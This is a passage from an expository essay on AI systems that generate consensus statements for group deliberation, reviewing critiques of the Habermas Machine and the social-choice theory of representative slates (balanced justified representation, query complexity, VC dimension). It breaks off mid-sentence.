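A system that selects texts for broad assent might learn to write vague ones. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues accept that in large groups the machine might produce short, bland statements with little substance. In small groups, the evidence suggests that vagueness explains at most part of the acceptance. The outside panel found the machine's statements more informative than the mediators'. The 2022 test in which Bakker and colleagues left out some members' opinions also supports this. Participants also moved closer together on positions such as "Taxes are too high", whose wording was the same before and after.

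A more direct test of whether endorsement shows agreement would be easy to run. Researchers could take members who disagreed at the start but endorsed the same statement, and ask each of them separately which of several concrete policies it supports. If they name opposite policies, they agreed on little beyond the wording.

Other critics object to the way people reach the agreement. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández points out that participants write twice and vote twice, always in private, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Palomo Hernández concludes that the process is not deliberation because participants don't exchange arguments. Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a similar argument in *Computation and Deliberation*, a *Communications of the ACM* blog post. Sætra argues that much of the work of democracy happens through friction between people,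 and the trials did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

Tessler partly conceded the point at a talk in 2025, calling the approach "minimally deliberative" and agreeing that it loses emotional cues and personal bonds, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025). The essay also reports more encouraging survey answers. Participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. An experiment could settle much of this dispute by assigning some groups to the machine and others to a moderated discussion of the same length, then measuring respect, trust and understanding of the other side as well as endorsement. The opinion-reading groups in the UK trials were too limited a comparison for this purpose.

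The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik raise a broader doubt about how much this work can do for democracy in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), published in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine paper. In a passage quoted by the science writer Philip Ball, they argue that preventing democratic erosion requires equal attention to political institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites. This concern is separate from vagueness, because a group could produce an excellent statement that no government ever acts on. Experiments with groups of five can't show whether a government would act.

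The deepest disagreement is about whether deliberation should aim at consensus. DeepMind named the machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Tessler and colleagues credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Palomo Hernández considers this a misreading. In Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asks people to be open to agreement when they argue, but an argument may end without agreement, and any result must remain open to challenge. The machine, by contrast, has failed if it doesn't produce an agreed text. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), is more sympathetic and thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive.

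In their essay, Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground requires less than consensus, because it consists of what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement can include both what the group agrees on and what it disagrees on, which can help prepare for a vote or a negotiation. They also stress that the machine only proposes statements, which the participants can reject.

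This is a good answer to the charge that the machine has to manufacture agreement, but it makes the trial results harder to interpret. Participants answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" Someone who wants higher taxes and someone who wants lower ones can both say yes to a text reporting that the group is divided over taxes. That is useful common ground in the essay's sense, but it isn't evidence that they agree about taxes. The endorsement ratings don't distinguish between accepting a description of the group and supporting a proposal. Future trials could separate the two by asking whether a statement describes the group accurately and, separately, whether the participant supports what it proposes.

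Developers could also require the machine to report disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes that every draft contain a line naming the conflicts of values that remain, and that participants be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Zaghouani offers this as a blueprint for others to test. A trial could measure how much such a line reduces endorsement, but not how large a reduction a group should accept. Even if everyone endorsed every statement, Palomo Hernández could still object that they should have argued it out, and their ratings could not show that the objection was wrong.

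## How can a short list of statements be guaranteed to represent a population?

The statements on a slate can contradict one another, so nobody has to accept all of them. But a slate can misrepresent a population, for example by ignoring a large minority or giving half of its statements to a tiny one. Fish and colleagues define a test for this, called balanced justified representation (BJR), and prove that a fairly simple procedure always produces a slate that passes it. The proof assumes that the procedure gets perfect answers to its queries.

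### Proofs about an oracle

Proving anything about a language model's output is hard, so Fish and colleagues prove their guarantee for an oracle and test real models separately.

One advantage is that the proof doesn't depend on any particular model, so it will hold just as well for future models, which should come closer to the oracle. Fish and colleagues call their theoretical results future-proof for this reason. Some queries are also easier to test than the whole procedure. Researchers can check a predicted rating by asking the person, but it isn't obvious how to check whether a slate represents a country. In slides for a 2025 talk, Boehmer and colleagues write that trusting the queries is enough to trust the whole process.

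This is only partly true. A theorem that assumes perfect answers doesn't cover nearly perfect ones, so Boehmer and colleagues had to prove a separate theorem for those. Answers to generative queries are also harder to check than predicted ratings, because nobody knows what the best possible statement is.

### The two queries

Let uᵢ(a) be participant i's utility for statement a. The discriminative query returns this number:

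DISC(i, a) = uᵢ(a)

The generative query takes a set S of participants and a number r:

GEN(S, r) = the statement a for which the r-th highest utility in S is as large as possible

If several statements are equally good, the oracle may return any of them.

Suppose six people rate three statements about a shopping street on a scale from 0 to 6. P proposes closing the street to cars, Q proposes keeping it open, and M proposes closing it at weekends. For simplicity, assume no other statements are possible.

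| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (close) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q (keep open) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| M (weekends) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

When the query is run on all six people, it returns P or Q if r is 3 or less, because their third-highest rating is 5 and M's is 3. It returns M if r is 4 or more, because M's fourth-highest rating is still 3, while P's and Q's is 1. A low r therefore favors a statement that a small group strongly prefers, and a high r favors one that more people find acceptable.

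### Justified representation

Fish and colleagues base their definition of a representative slate on the theory of committee elections, where voters fill several seats at once. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) considers elections in which each voter approves some of the candidates. If n voters elect k members, each member corresponds to n/k voters, so a group of that size has a reasonable claim to one seat. A committee satisfies justified representation if, whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a member of the committee. Aziz and colleagues proved that such a committee always exists, although several prominent voting rules can fail to elect one.

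Requiring a representative for only one member of a group is a stronger condition than it may seem, because it also applies to every large enough part of the group. Suppose that 100 voters elect a committee of five, so that every 20 voters deserve one member, and that 60 voters approve the same candidate. If 20 of those 60 approved nobody on the committee, they would themselves be a group without a representative, which the condition forbids. So at most 19 of the 60 can go without a representative.

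Fish and colleagues extend the idea from approvals to ratings, and from a list of candidates to all possible statements. They also require an assignment, written ω, that matches every participant i to one statement ω(i) on the slate. The assignment must be balanced, meaning that each statement gets n/k participants, rounded up or down. A slate of k statements satisfies BJR if there is a balanced assignment for which no coalition S, statement a and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

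1. |S| ≥ n/k
2. uᵢ(a) ≥ θ for every i in S
3. uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

If a coalition is large enough to deserve a statement and its members all rate the same statement at θ or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate at θ or higher. The statement that the coalition agrees on can be any text, including one that nobody has written yet.

The BJR test compares ratings between people but never adds or averages them, so replacing the ratings 4, 5 and 6 with 10, 100 and 1,000 for everybody would not change the result. It therefore assumes less than the welfare functions in the 2022 DeepMind system, which needed the size of each rating to be meaningful. But it still assumes that people use the scale in roughly the same way. If a cautious rater gives a 4 where others would give a 6, the test may leave that person out of a coalition they belong to.

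### Why the assignment must be balanced

Without the balance requirement, each participant could count their favorite statement as their own. If people only approved or disapproved of statements, BJR would then be the same as ordinary justified representation, which is too weak for a summary of public opinion.

Suppose nine of ten people hold view X, the tenth holds the opposite view, and the slate has ten places. If five statements support X and five oppose it, everybody can find a statement they like, so the slate satisfies justified representation. But a reader would think opinion was evenly divided. Boehmer and colleagues call the slate in a similar example highly misleading.

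BJR rules out this slate. With ten people and ten places, each statement must be assigned to exactly one person. Five people must therefore get statements against X, but only one person agrees with those statements, so at least four supporters of X get a statement they reject. Since n/k is 1, each of these four people is a large enough coalition to object. A slate satisfies BJR here only if nine statements support X and one opposes it.

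Justified representation can also leave most of a slate unconstrained. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy it on a slate of seven, in which case the other five could be anything.

However, balance makes repetition more likely. The ten-person slate needs nine statements in favor of X, and they may all make the same point. Fish and colleagues allow the same statement to appear more than once, arguing that this can be appropriate when several segments of the population have identical preferences. Hafid and colleagues consider redundancy a flaw because a slate has to be short. Their method adds opinions that attract different voters, as long as the balance conditions still hold. On data from Remesh, it gave the best compromise between proportionality and diversity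 for slates of up to about five opinions. They did not try to prove that a slate with both properties always exists.

Much of this conflict seems avoidable. Repetition matters because it shows how common a view is, and a slate could show that in less space by listing each distinct statement once, with the share of participants assigned to it.

Balance can also produce odd assignments. If four of six people love P and the slate has two places, only three of the four can be assigned to P. The fourth counts as represented by the other statement, even if they hate it. This doesn't violate BJR, because one person is too small a coalition to object. It does little harm in practice, since the fourth person's view is still on the slate.

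### How the process builds a slate

The procedure that Fish and colleagues call Process 1 starts with all the participants and an empty slate. It repeats three steps until the slate has k statements:

1. Call GEN(S, r), where S is the set of participants who remain and r is n/k rounded up, and add the resulting statement to the slate.
2. Use DISC to find out how highly each remaining participant rates the new statement.
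3. Assign the n/k participants with the highest ratings to the statement, and remove them from S.

If n/k isn't a whole number, each early round removes one more person than each later round. With 103 participants and five statements, for example, the first three rounds remove 21 people each and the last two remove 20 each.

With 100 participants and five statements, the process makes five generative queries and 300 discriminative queries (100 in the first round, then 80, 60, 40 and 20). These numbers are small only because the generative queries handle the search through all possible texts. The first generative query has to process the opinions of all 100 people at once.

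The shopping street example has six people and two places, so r is 3. In the first round, the third-highest rating is 5 for P, 5 for Q and 3 for M. P and Q tie, so suppose the query returns P. Persons 1, 2 and 3 give P its highest ratings, so the process assigns them to P and removes them. With only persons 4, 5 and 6 left, the third-highest rating for each statement is the lowest, which is 5 for Q, 3 for M and 0 for P, so the process adds Q. Everybody now has a statement they rate at 5 or 6. The slate would have been the same if the query had returned Q first.

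A slate that contains M twice fails the test. Someone looking for common ground might still choose it, because M has both the highest average rating (3.33, against 3 for P and Q) and the highest minimum. Persons 1, 2 and 3 are half of the population, which is enough to deserve one of the two places. They all rate P at 5 or higher, but each is assigned a copy of M, which they rate at 3 or 4. All three conditions therefore hold with θ = 5. The same argument applies to persons 4, 5 and 6, with Q in place of P. Of the six slates possible in this example, only the one with P and Q passes.

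If the town needed only one statement, M would be a better choice than P, but we couldn't use BJR to show that. With only one place, the only coalition large enough to object is the whole population. Some people rate P highly, so the whole population wouldn't object, and P would satisfy BJR despite its two ratings of 0. Guaranteeing groups proportional representation is only a useful protection when the list has several places to divide among them.

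### Why the process always passes

The proof follows the argument that Aziz and colleagues used for a simpler rule called Greedy Approval Voting. Suppose the process produces a slate that fails the test under the assignment the process made. Then there is a coalition of at least n/k people who all rate the same statement a at θ or higher, but who were each assigned a statement they rate below θ.

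The process eventually removes every participant, so it must remove some member of this coalition first, say Kim. When the round that removes Kim begins, the whole coalition is still present. So at least n/k of the remaining participants rate a at θ or higher, and the query could have returned a.

If the query returned a different statement, that statement was at least as good by the query's measure, so at least n/k of the remaining participants rate it at θ or higher. The process assigns the statement to the people who rate it highest, including Kim. Kim therefore rates their assigned statement at θ or higher, which contradicts the assumption that every member of the coalition was assigned to something worse. The way the process removes people also keeps the assignment balanced, so the slate satisfies BJR.

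This argument works for any statement a, so the guarantee covers all possible texts, not just a list of drafts. Nobody has to identify a or search for the coalition that wants it among the roughly 10³⁰ that a hundred people can form. The process only has to ensure in each round that no available statement would have done better than the one chosen.

The proof therefore depends heavily on the generative query returning the best statement. If the query returns a good statement that isn't the best, a could have been better than it, and Kim may end up with a statement they rate below θ. The discriminative query must also be accurate, because a wrong prediction could assign the statement to somebody who dislikes it. The proof requires the oracle only to get the ratings and the maximum right, not to explain its answers or represent anyone's reasoning.

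### Why the test uses a shared threshold

A list of statements can satisfy BJR even when some people have a complaint that sounds reasonable. Suppose that two people form a large enough coalition, and both prefer statement b to the statements they have. The first person rates their current statement 1 and b 2, while the second rates their current statement 0 and b 1. BJR doesn't count this as a violation, because θ would have to be above 1, the first person's current rating, but no higher than 1, the second person's rating of b.

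A stronger test would count any coalition of at least n/k people who all strictly prefer another statement to the ones assigned to them. Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate can pass such a test. In their example, six people share three places, so any two of them deserve one. Three of the people rate three statements as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
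| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The other three people rate three statements of their own in the same pattern. Nobody rates any of the other trio's statements above 0.

The slate has only three places for two trios, so at least one trio gets no more than one of its own statements. Suppose the trio in the table gets only a. Persons 2 and 3 then both prefer b, which would raise person 2's rating from at most 1 to 2 and person 3's from 0 to 1. If the trio gets only b, persons 1 and 3 both prefer c. If it gets only c, persons 1 and 2 both prefer a. If it gets none of the three, each of these pairs still prefers the same statement. So for any slate, there are two people who both prefer some missing statement to everything on it.

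Process 1 still produces a slate that satisfies BJR here, but the slate may serve someone very badly. The process could assign statement a to persons 1 and 2 and do the equivalent in the other trio. The remaining two people, one from each trio, have no statement in common, so at least one of them would rate the last statement 0.

Boehmer and colleagues add that even deciding whether any slate passes a test without a shared threshold is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A procedure that aimed for this stronger guarantee might spend a long time searching for a slate that doesn't exist.

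Researchers who study committee elections have run into the same difficulty with the core, the set of committees that no coalition could improve on with its proportional share of the seats. The core can be empty when preferences lack structure, but *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021) shows that it is never empty when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favorite.

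Another option is to require a larger coalition before an objection counts. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) proves that a stable committee always exists if the coalition must be 32 times its proportional size. According to *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026), later work has reduced the factor to 3.65. With 100 people and five seats, a coalition would still need 73 members to claim one seat. BJR keeps the requirement at 20 and instead requires a shared threshold. This seems better for statements, because the objections it excludes come from people who already have a statement they rate as highly as some other member of the coalition rates the alternative.

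### One statement per person

BJR uses only each participant's utility for the statement assigned to them. Other tests add up a participant's utilities for every statement on the slate. One is extended justified representation, the stronger condition that Aziz and colleagues introduced and later researchers adapted to ratings.

Fish and colleagues defend their choice of BJR over extended justified representation with an example of two people and a list with room for two statements. Each person has a statement that fits their view precisely, which they rate 3 and the other person rates 0. There are also two vaguer statements that both people rate 2. BJR requires the two precise statements. If utilities are added up, extended justified representation requires the two vague ones, because together they are worth 4 to each person and the precise ones are worth only 3.

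The precise statements seem better for a report on what people think, because two rough descriptions of somebody's view don't add up to an exact one. But the vague statements could be better if the slate were the starting point for a negotiation, since they are the only ones that both people can accept.

The assumption is a bigger problem when a person holds several separate views. Someone who wants a street closed to cars and also wants more buses might be better represented by two statements than by one, but BJR doesn't account for this. It may also give a large group fewer statements than its size would justify. In another of Fish and colleagues' examples, six people share four places, and three of them agree on two statements, which would be their proportional share. A slate can satisfy BJR while including only one statement that any of the three like, and only two of them like it. The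 third person can't object alone, because a group needs at least one and a half people to deserve a place and the other two are already satisfied.

Boehmer and colleagues reply that the limitation is smaller than it looks. Their version of BJR limits the slate's total length instead of the number of statements, so one text can cover both closing the street and adding buses if its supporters' combined share of the word limit is large enough. If any two statements can be joined, and each person's utility for the joined text is at least the sum of their utilities for the two statements, then this version of BJR implies extended justified representation.

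The assumption about joined texts is doubtful, however. On a scale that ends at 6, a person who rates two statements 6 each can't rate the combination 12. People may also rate a combination lower than its parts. A resident who wants more buses but opposes closing the street might reject a text that proposes both, even if the two ratings add up to at least mild approval.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies AI assistants that consult simulations of a few individuals before answering a contentious question. Those few are meant to represent a whole population, and the paper uses a test that lets larger groups claim several places directly. Suppose a group is large enough to deserve ℓ places, and all its members give the same unselected response a score of at least t. The slate must then contain at least ℓ responses that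 each get t or more from at least one member of the group.

This test avoids several of the problems above without assigning anyone to a statement. It rejects the slate that gives three of six people only one of four places, and it accepts the two precise statements in the two-person example. But each response has to please only one member of the group. Three quarters of a group's share could go to responses that one member likes and everyone else in the group rejects, provided that no smaller part of the group then has a claim of its own. BJR is stricter here because it depends on how many people each statement has to represent.

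To meet their condition, Kraiczy and colleagues give each person a budget of one unit and charge n/k units for each place on the list. They lower the required score step by step and add a response as soon as the people who score it at least that highly can pay for it together. Anyone with budget left can help pay for later responses, whereas Process 1 removes people completely after one statement. The method selects from responses that the simulations have already produced, so its guarantee covers only those responses, not every possible text.

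Under either test, a group with fewer than n/k members is not guaranteed a place, however strongly its members agree. In one of Kraiczy and colleagues' examples, about 80 percent of simulated people said that pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors when they invest. The slate had four places, so a group needed 25 percent of the population to be guaranteed one, and the opponents were too few. With five places, the threshold would have been 20 percent, and they might just have qualified. Whoever chooses the length of the slate therefore also decides how large a minority must be to be guaranteed a place.

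## Does generating texts remove the need to go through every alternative?

For slates, generating texts removes the need to list the alternatives, but they must still be searched. The guarantee for Process 1 covers every possible text only because the proof assumes that each generative query returns the best text. The proof also assumes that a single query can cover every participant. If a query can cover only some of them, the guarantee fails unless people's opinions have some structure.

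### The search inside the query

Suppose there are 10⁵⁰ sensible fifty-word statements about a housing estate, and the first query returns one whose 20th-highest rating is 5. If the query is perfect, none of the other statements has a 20th-highest rating higher than 5. The proof needs a guarantee like this in every round, and it assumes that the oracle provides it without counting the work of searching the alternatives.

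Fish and colleagues show that Process 1 runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of participants and statements. This counts each query as one step, however much work the oracle does. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can optimise over all statements in practice, so they can't measure how far their own query falls short of an exact optimisation.

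Boehmer and colleagues computed perfect answers in a simulation, but only for a tiny invented world with five issues and five possible positions on each. A statement could cover any number of the issues, which gave fewer than 7,800 possible statements, so a computer could check them all.

In practice, a query searches far fewer texts than the oracle is supposed to. In their survey on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for the best statement in a single request, but the result changed too little with *r*, the number of people the statement had to please. They then used a clustering algorithm to find sets of people with similar views, had the model write a statement for each set, and used predicted ratings to choose among the statements. Over five rounds, this design produces at most 35 new statements. Even if the slate is the best one available from those drafts, that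 tells us little about whether texts the model never wrote would have been better.

A search can sometimes find the best text without checking every one. Imagine that opinions and statements are points on a map, and that everyone likes a statement less the further it is from their own opinion. The statement with the highest minimum rating is then at the centre of the smallest circle that contains everybody, and a computer can find that point directly. A language model may do something loosely similar when it identifies what a group's opinions have in common. But this only works because the opinions have a pattern. If we couldn't use ratings of one text to predict ratings of similar texts, we would have to check them all to be sure of finding the best one.

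### Queries that cover only some participants

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fish and colleagues estimate that describing one participant can easily take hundreds of tokens. GPT-4o's window holds 128,000 tokens, enough to describe about 250 people at 500 tokens each. *LoRe* (2025), a paper on personalising language models, describes windows of up to 2 million tokens, which would fit descriptions of 4,000 people but not of a national population. Models may also use very long inputs poorly.

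Fish and colleagues prove that combining the answers to generative queries about small sets of participants can't guarantee BJR if each query covers at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people, where n is the number of participants and k the number of statements. With 100 participants and five statements, queries that each cover 16 or fewer people aren't enough.

Suppose all 100 people rate one popular statement 5. For every set of up to 16 people, there is also a niche statement that those people rate 6 and everybody else rates 0. Any generative query about 16 or fewer people returns a niche statement, because those people rate it higher than the popular one. The process therefore never generates the popular statement. Discriminative queries don't help, because they can only rate statements that the process already has.

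The slate ends up with five niche statements, which please at most 80 people. At least 20 others rate everything on the slate 0 but rate the popular statement 5, and 20 people are enough to deserve a statement on the slate. The slate fails the test no matter how many queries the process makes. Fish and colleagues call this overshadowing. Their example uses approvals instead of ratings and lets the oracle break ties in favor of the niche statements.

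They describe such examples as contrived, and this one needs more than 10¹⁸ niche statements. But a milder version seems possible. A model that tries to please sixteen particular people could include a separate demand for each of them, such as a bench by the school or a later bus. All sixteen might like the result, while everyone else sees a list of things they never asked for. A word limit helps because a fifty-word statement has room for only a few such demands.

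BJR becomes possible if each query can cover n/k people (rounded up). To find the best statement for 100 people with *r* = 20, the process runs a query for the best statement for every set of 20 people. It then predicts how all 100 would rate each result and keeps the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest. This works because one of the queries covers the 20 people who most like the best statement, and that query returns a statement at least as good for them.

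But the process avoids a query that covers everybody only by going through all the possible groups of people. With 100 people, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20, so the first round alone would take around 17,000 years at a billion queries a second.

### The number of queries

Fish and colleagues also prove that trying every group is not just a clumsy method that a cleverer process could avoid. If each generative query covers n/8 people, a process that guarantees BJR needs at least this many of them:

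(2/k) × e^(n/(12k))

The proof hides several popular statements at random. For example, with 1,000 people and a slate of ten statements, it randomly divides the people into five camps of about 200. Each camp has a statement that all its members like and nobody else does. Every set of 50 people also has its own niche statements.

A query about 125 people will include about 25 members of each camp. It is only sure to return a camp's statement if more than 50 of the 125 belong to that camp, because otherwise some niche statement pleases just as many. For any one camp, the chance of this is at most about 1 in 4,000. So for any process that makes fewer than about 830 queries, there is some division into camps for which every query can return a niche statement. The ten statements the process chooses would then please at most 500 people. The other 500 are spread over five camps, so at least one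 camp has 100 of them, which is enough to deserve a place.

The formula gives these minimum numbers of queries:

| Participants | Slate of five | Slate of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 million | 830 |
| 10,000 | 10⁷² | 3 × 10³⁵ |

The required number of queries is manageable for a group of 100, but it soon becomes unmanageable as the group grows. The table understates the problem for a slate of five. An eighth of the participants is 12.5 percent, below the 16 percent limit from the first result, so no number of queries would be enough. The second result adds to the first only for slates of about eight statements or more.

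Both results concern the worst case. No process with so few queries can succeed on every population, although for any particular population, some process would succeed quickly by happening to ask about the right people.

### VC dimension

Overshadowing requires a huge variety of statements, each appealing to a different set of people. Fish and colleagues measure this variety with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a concept from machine learning.

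The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of people, with any views that could occur, that statements can split in every possible way. This means that for every subset of the group, there is a statement and a rating θ such that everyone in the subset rates the statement at θ or higher and everyone else in the group rates it below θ. If there is no largest such group, the VC dimension is infinite.

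For example, suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right, and people like a statement less the further it is from their own position. With two people, we can find a statement that appeals to both, to either one alone, or to neither. With three people, no statement appeals to the outer two but not the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. In general, the VC dimension is one more than the number of dimensions on which opinions vary, so it is 4 if they vary on social policy, economic policy and religion. In the overshadowing example with 100 people, the VC dimension is at least 16, and it grows in proportion to the population.

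Fish and colleagues think a very high VC dimension is unlikely in reality, because it would require statements that people at opposite extremes support and people in the middle reject. Such statements do exist, since both extremes might agree that "the current law is unacceptable", one side because it goes too far and the other because it doesn't go far enough. But a few of them would raise the VC dimension only slightly. They should also be rarer on a slate, because Fish and colleagues want each statement to express a whole viewpoint, which would include what should replace the law.

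### Asking about a random sample

If the VC dimension is finite, a query about a random sample can replace a query about everyone. Fish and colleagues call this version Process 2. For a slate of five, each round works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from the whole population, and leave out anyone who already has a statement.
2. Ask for the statement with the best rating at the 19 percent mark. With a sample of 10,000, for example, this means the highest possible 1,900th-highest rating.
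3. Predict how everyone who remains in the population would rate the statement, and assign it to the 18 percent of the population with the highest ratings.

Process 1 would use 20 percent in both places. The lower figures allow for a sampling error of one percentage point in each direction. If 20 percent of the population would rate some statement at 5 or higher, at least 19 percent of the sample should too. The query then returns a statement that at least 19 percent of the sample rate that highly, so at least 18 percent of the population should rate it that highly too. After five rounds, 10 percent of the people are left over, and the process spreads them across the five statements. They are too few to form a coalition of their own, so any coalition that could object has a member who received a statement in one of the rounds. The rest of the proof is the same as for Process 1.

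The VC dimension matters because the generative query picks its statement after looking at the sample, so the sample has to be accurate for every possible statement at once. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people only has to measure support for one statement, chosen beforehand, which it can do to within about three percentage points. In the overshadowing example, the query picks a statement that everyone in the sample loves and everyone else hates. A low VC dimension means that statements can't fit the sample so closely by chance.

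The required sample size is proportional to

k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ))

where d is the VC dimension, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and log is the natural logarithm. The number of participants doesn't appear, so a sample that is large enough for a big city is also large enough for a country. With five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives 625 × (4 + 15.4), or about 12,000 people. Other assumptions about opinions give these figures for the same slate length and failure probability:

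| Structure of opinions | VC dimension | People per query, before the constant |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 2 | 11,000 |
| Three dimensions | 4 | 12,000 |
| Ten dimensions | 11 | 17,000 |
| Twenty dimensions | 21 | 23,000 |
| No assumption, fifty-word texts | about 1,000 | 630,000 |

The last row follows from the number of possible texts. Singling out every subset of d people takes roughly 2^d different texts. There are at most 10³⁰⁰ sequences of fifty words, which is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the VC dimension can't be much above 1,000, whatever people's preferences are.

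The sample size often depends more on the length of the slate than on the structure of opinions. Going from three dimensions to twenty less than doubles the sample, but going from five statements to ten raises it from 12,000 to about 200,000.

All of these figures leave out a constant, which the theorem doesn't state. In the proof, the sample size is 16C times the formula, and one step requires C to be at least 32, so the 12,000 people become more than 6 million. Process 2 also queries everyone if the population is no more than twice the sample size, so the proof gives no saving for populations below about 12 million. Proofs of this kind usually produce constants far larger than necessary, so the true requirement is probably much lower. But even 12,000 people at 500 tokens each would take 6 million tokens, three times the largest window that *LoRe* mentions.

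Sampling reduces how many people each query in Process 2 has to cover, but the query must still return the best of all possible statements for the people in the sample. A low VC dimension limits how varied the patterns of support can be, but it doesn't make this search easy, because it doesn't reveal which text has which pattern.

Results for ordinary elections suggest that much smaller samples could work in practice. In *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, Kehne (2026) asks how many randomly chosen voters are needed to find a committee of k candidates that satisfies justified representation. Unlike in Process 2, the list of candidates is fixed and nobody predicts the views of people outside the sample. Leaving aside constants and smaller factors, a sample of about k⁴ × log m voters is always enough for m candidates, and some elections require at least k³. For m = 10³⁰⁰, log m is only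 about 690, so even a list that long calls for a moderate number of voters. However, someone would still have to find out which candidates on the list those voters approve.

Kehne also took samples of 10 to 250 ballots from five participatory budgeting elections in Warsaw and Amsterdam. The chance of finding a representative committee rose much faster with the sample size than the theory implies. In one of these elections, the task was to choose twelve of 53 projects, which makes k⁴ × log m over 80,000. Kehne proves that in the hardest cases, voters fall into k blocs of nearly equal size with little overlap. Such cases are probably rare. These results don't carry over directly to slates of statements, because Kehne leaves open what sample size BJR requires.

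### Do real opinions have enough structure?

No one seems to have published a measurement of the VC dimension of real opinions, and measuring it directly would be difficult. To show that it is at least ten, researchers would need ten people and a statement for each of their 1,024 subsets. No experiment can show that it is at most ten, because researchers would have to rule out such a collection of statements for every set of eleven people, considering every possible text.

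The closest evidence comes from Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They used 11 datasets from Polis, Remesh and the surveys of Fish and colleagues, with 1,462 participants. They embedded each participant's own text and each statement, then learned a map for each topic on which people should be closer to the statements they prefer. They tried maps with one to 100 dimensions, and accuracy stopped improving at 20. With 20 dimensions, the maps correctly predicted which of two statements a person preferred 77.6 percent of the time. A more flexible, nonlinear model did worse, at 73.5 percent.

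If a twenty-dimensional map fully described people's opinions, the VC dimension would be 21, which would favor Process 2. But the maps still get more than a fifth of the pairs wrong. Some of these errors must be noise, since people don't always rate consistently. Others could come from patterns of support that no such map can represent, which could raise the VC dimension. The limited data may also explain why adding dimensions didn't help.

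Other estimates of the number of dimensions vary widely. *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (2023) places 11,614 survey respondents on a two-dimensional map based on their answers to 29 questions. Adding a third or fourth dimension didn't improve predictions of respondents' political leaning, but predicting political leaning is a much coarser task than predicting how someone will rate a paragraph. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) cites research suggesting that political opinions in the UK have ten dimensions.

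In *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, Zeitlin and Coupette (2025) cite growing evidence that maps with very few dimensions fit real preferences poorly, even in politics. They also prove that a map with as many dimensions as people can reproduce any set of rankings. So being able to map opinions doesn't show that they have much structure unless the map needs few dimensions.

For Process 2, it would be more useful to test directly whether a sample is large enough. Researchers could have a model write the best statement it can for a random sample, then ask both the sample and a fresh group to rate it. If the sample liked the statement much more, the model would have tailored it to the sample. Repeating this with larger samples would show how many people a query needs, without requiring the VC dimension. The test would also use texts that models actually write, which are probably less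 varied than all the texts an oracle could find.

### Guarantees against a shorter list

Another way to avoid searching every text is to settle for a guarantee against fewer alternatives. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* chooses among people instead of texts. Each of the n people has a simulation that could answer a question, so there are n possible responses. The method predicts the simulations' viewpoints and asks only k simulations to respond. Its guarantee is approximate, and becomes weaker if the simulations represent the people poorly or if the method predicts the simulations' viewpoints incorrectly.

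Fish and colleagues propose a check for high-stakes decisions. Once the process has produced a slate, participants would vote on it alongside statements by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a coalition grounds to object under BJR. Otherwise, they could run the process again or choose a slate that passes the check against the participants' own statements. This check would work even if the model's answers were completely wrong. But people would again have to vote on a list, and the check covers only the texts on that list. With hundreds of statements, participants would probably vote on only a fraction of them, as they do on Polis.

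## What is left of the guarantee when the model answers imperfectly?

The proofs for Process 1 and Process 2 assume that the model answers perfectly. Boehmer and colleagues replaced this assumption with limits on how wrong the answers can be, and proved a weaker form of BJR that depends on those limits. If the errors are small, large groups keep some protection against very poor outcomes. But if even one predicted rating could be off by three levels on a seven-point scale, the theorem no longer guarantees anyone protection.

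### A budget of words

Process 1 requires the number of statements to be fixed in advance but doesn't limit their length, so a slate of five could run to several pages. Boehmer and colleagues instead give the whole slate a budget of B words, and the process can select any number of statements within it. Each of the n participants controls an equal share of the budget. With 300 participants and 300 words, for example, each person controls one word, so a 30-word statement needs the support of 30 people.

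The BJR test carries over with two changes. The assignment ω must now match participants to statements in proportion to length, and a coalition can only demand a text that its members can jointly pay for. To allow for errors, Boehmer and colleagues add two numbers: b is a loss in rating levels that the test tolerates, and d is how many times larger than normal a coalition must be before it can object. If c(a) is the length of statement a, the three conditions for an objection become:

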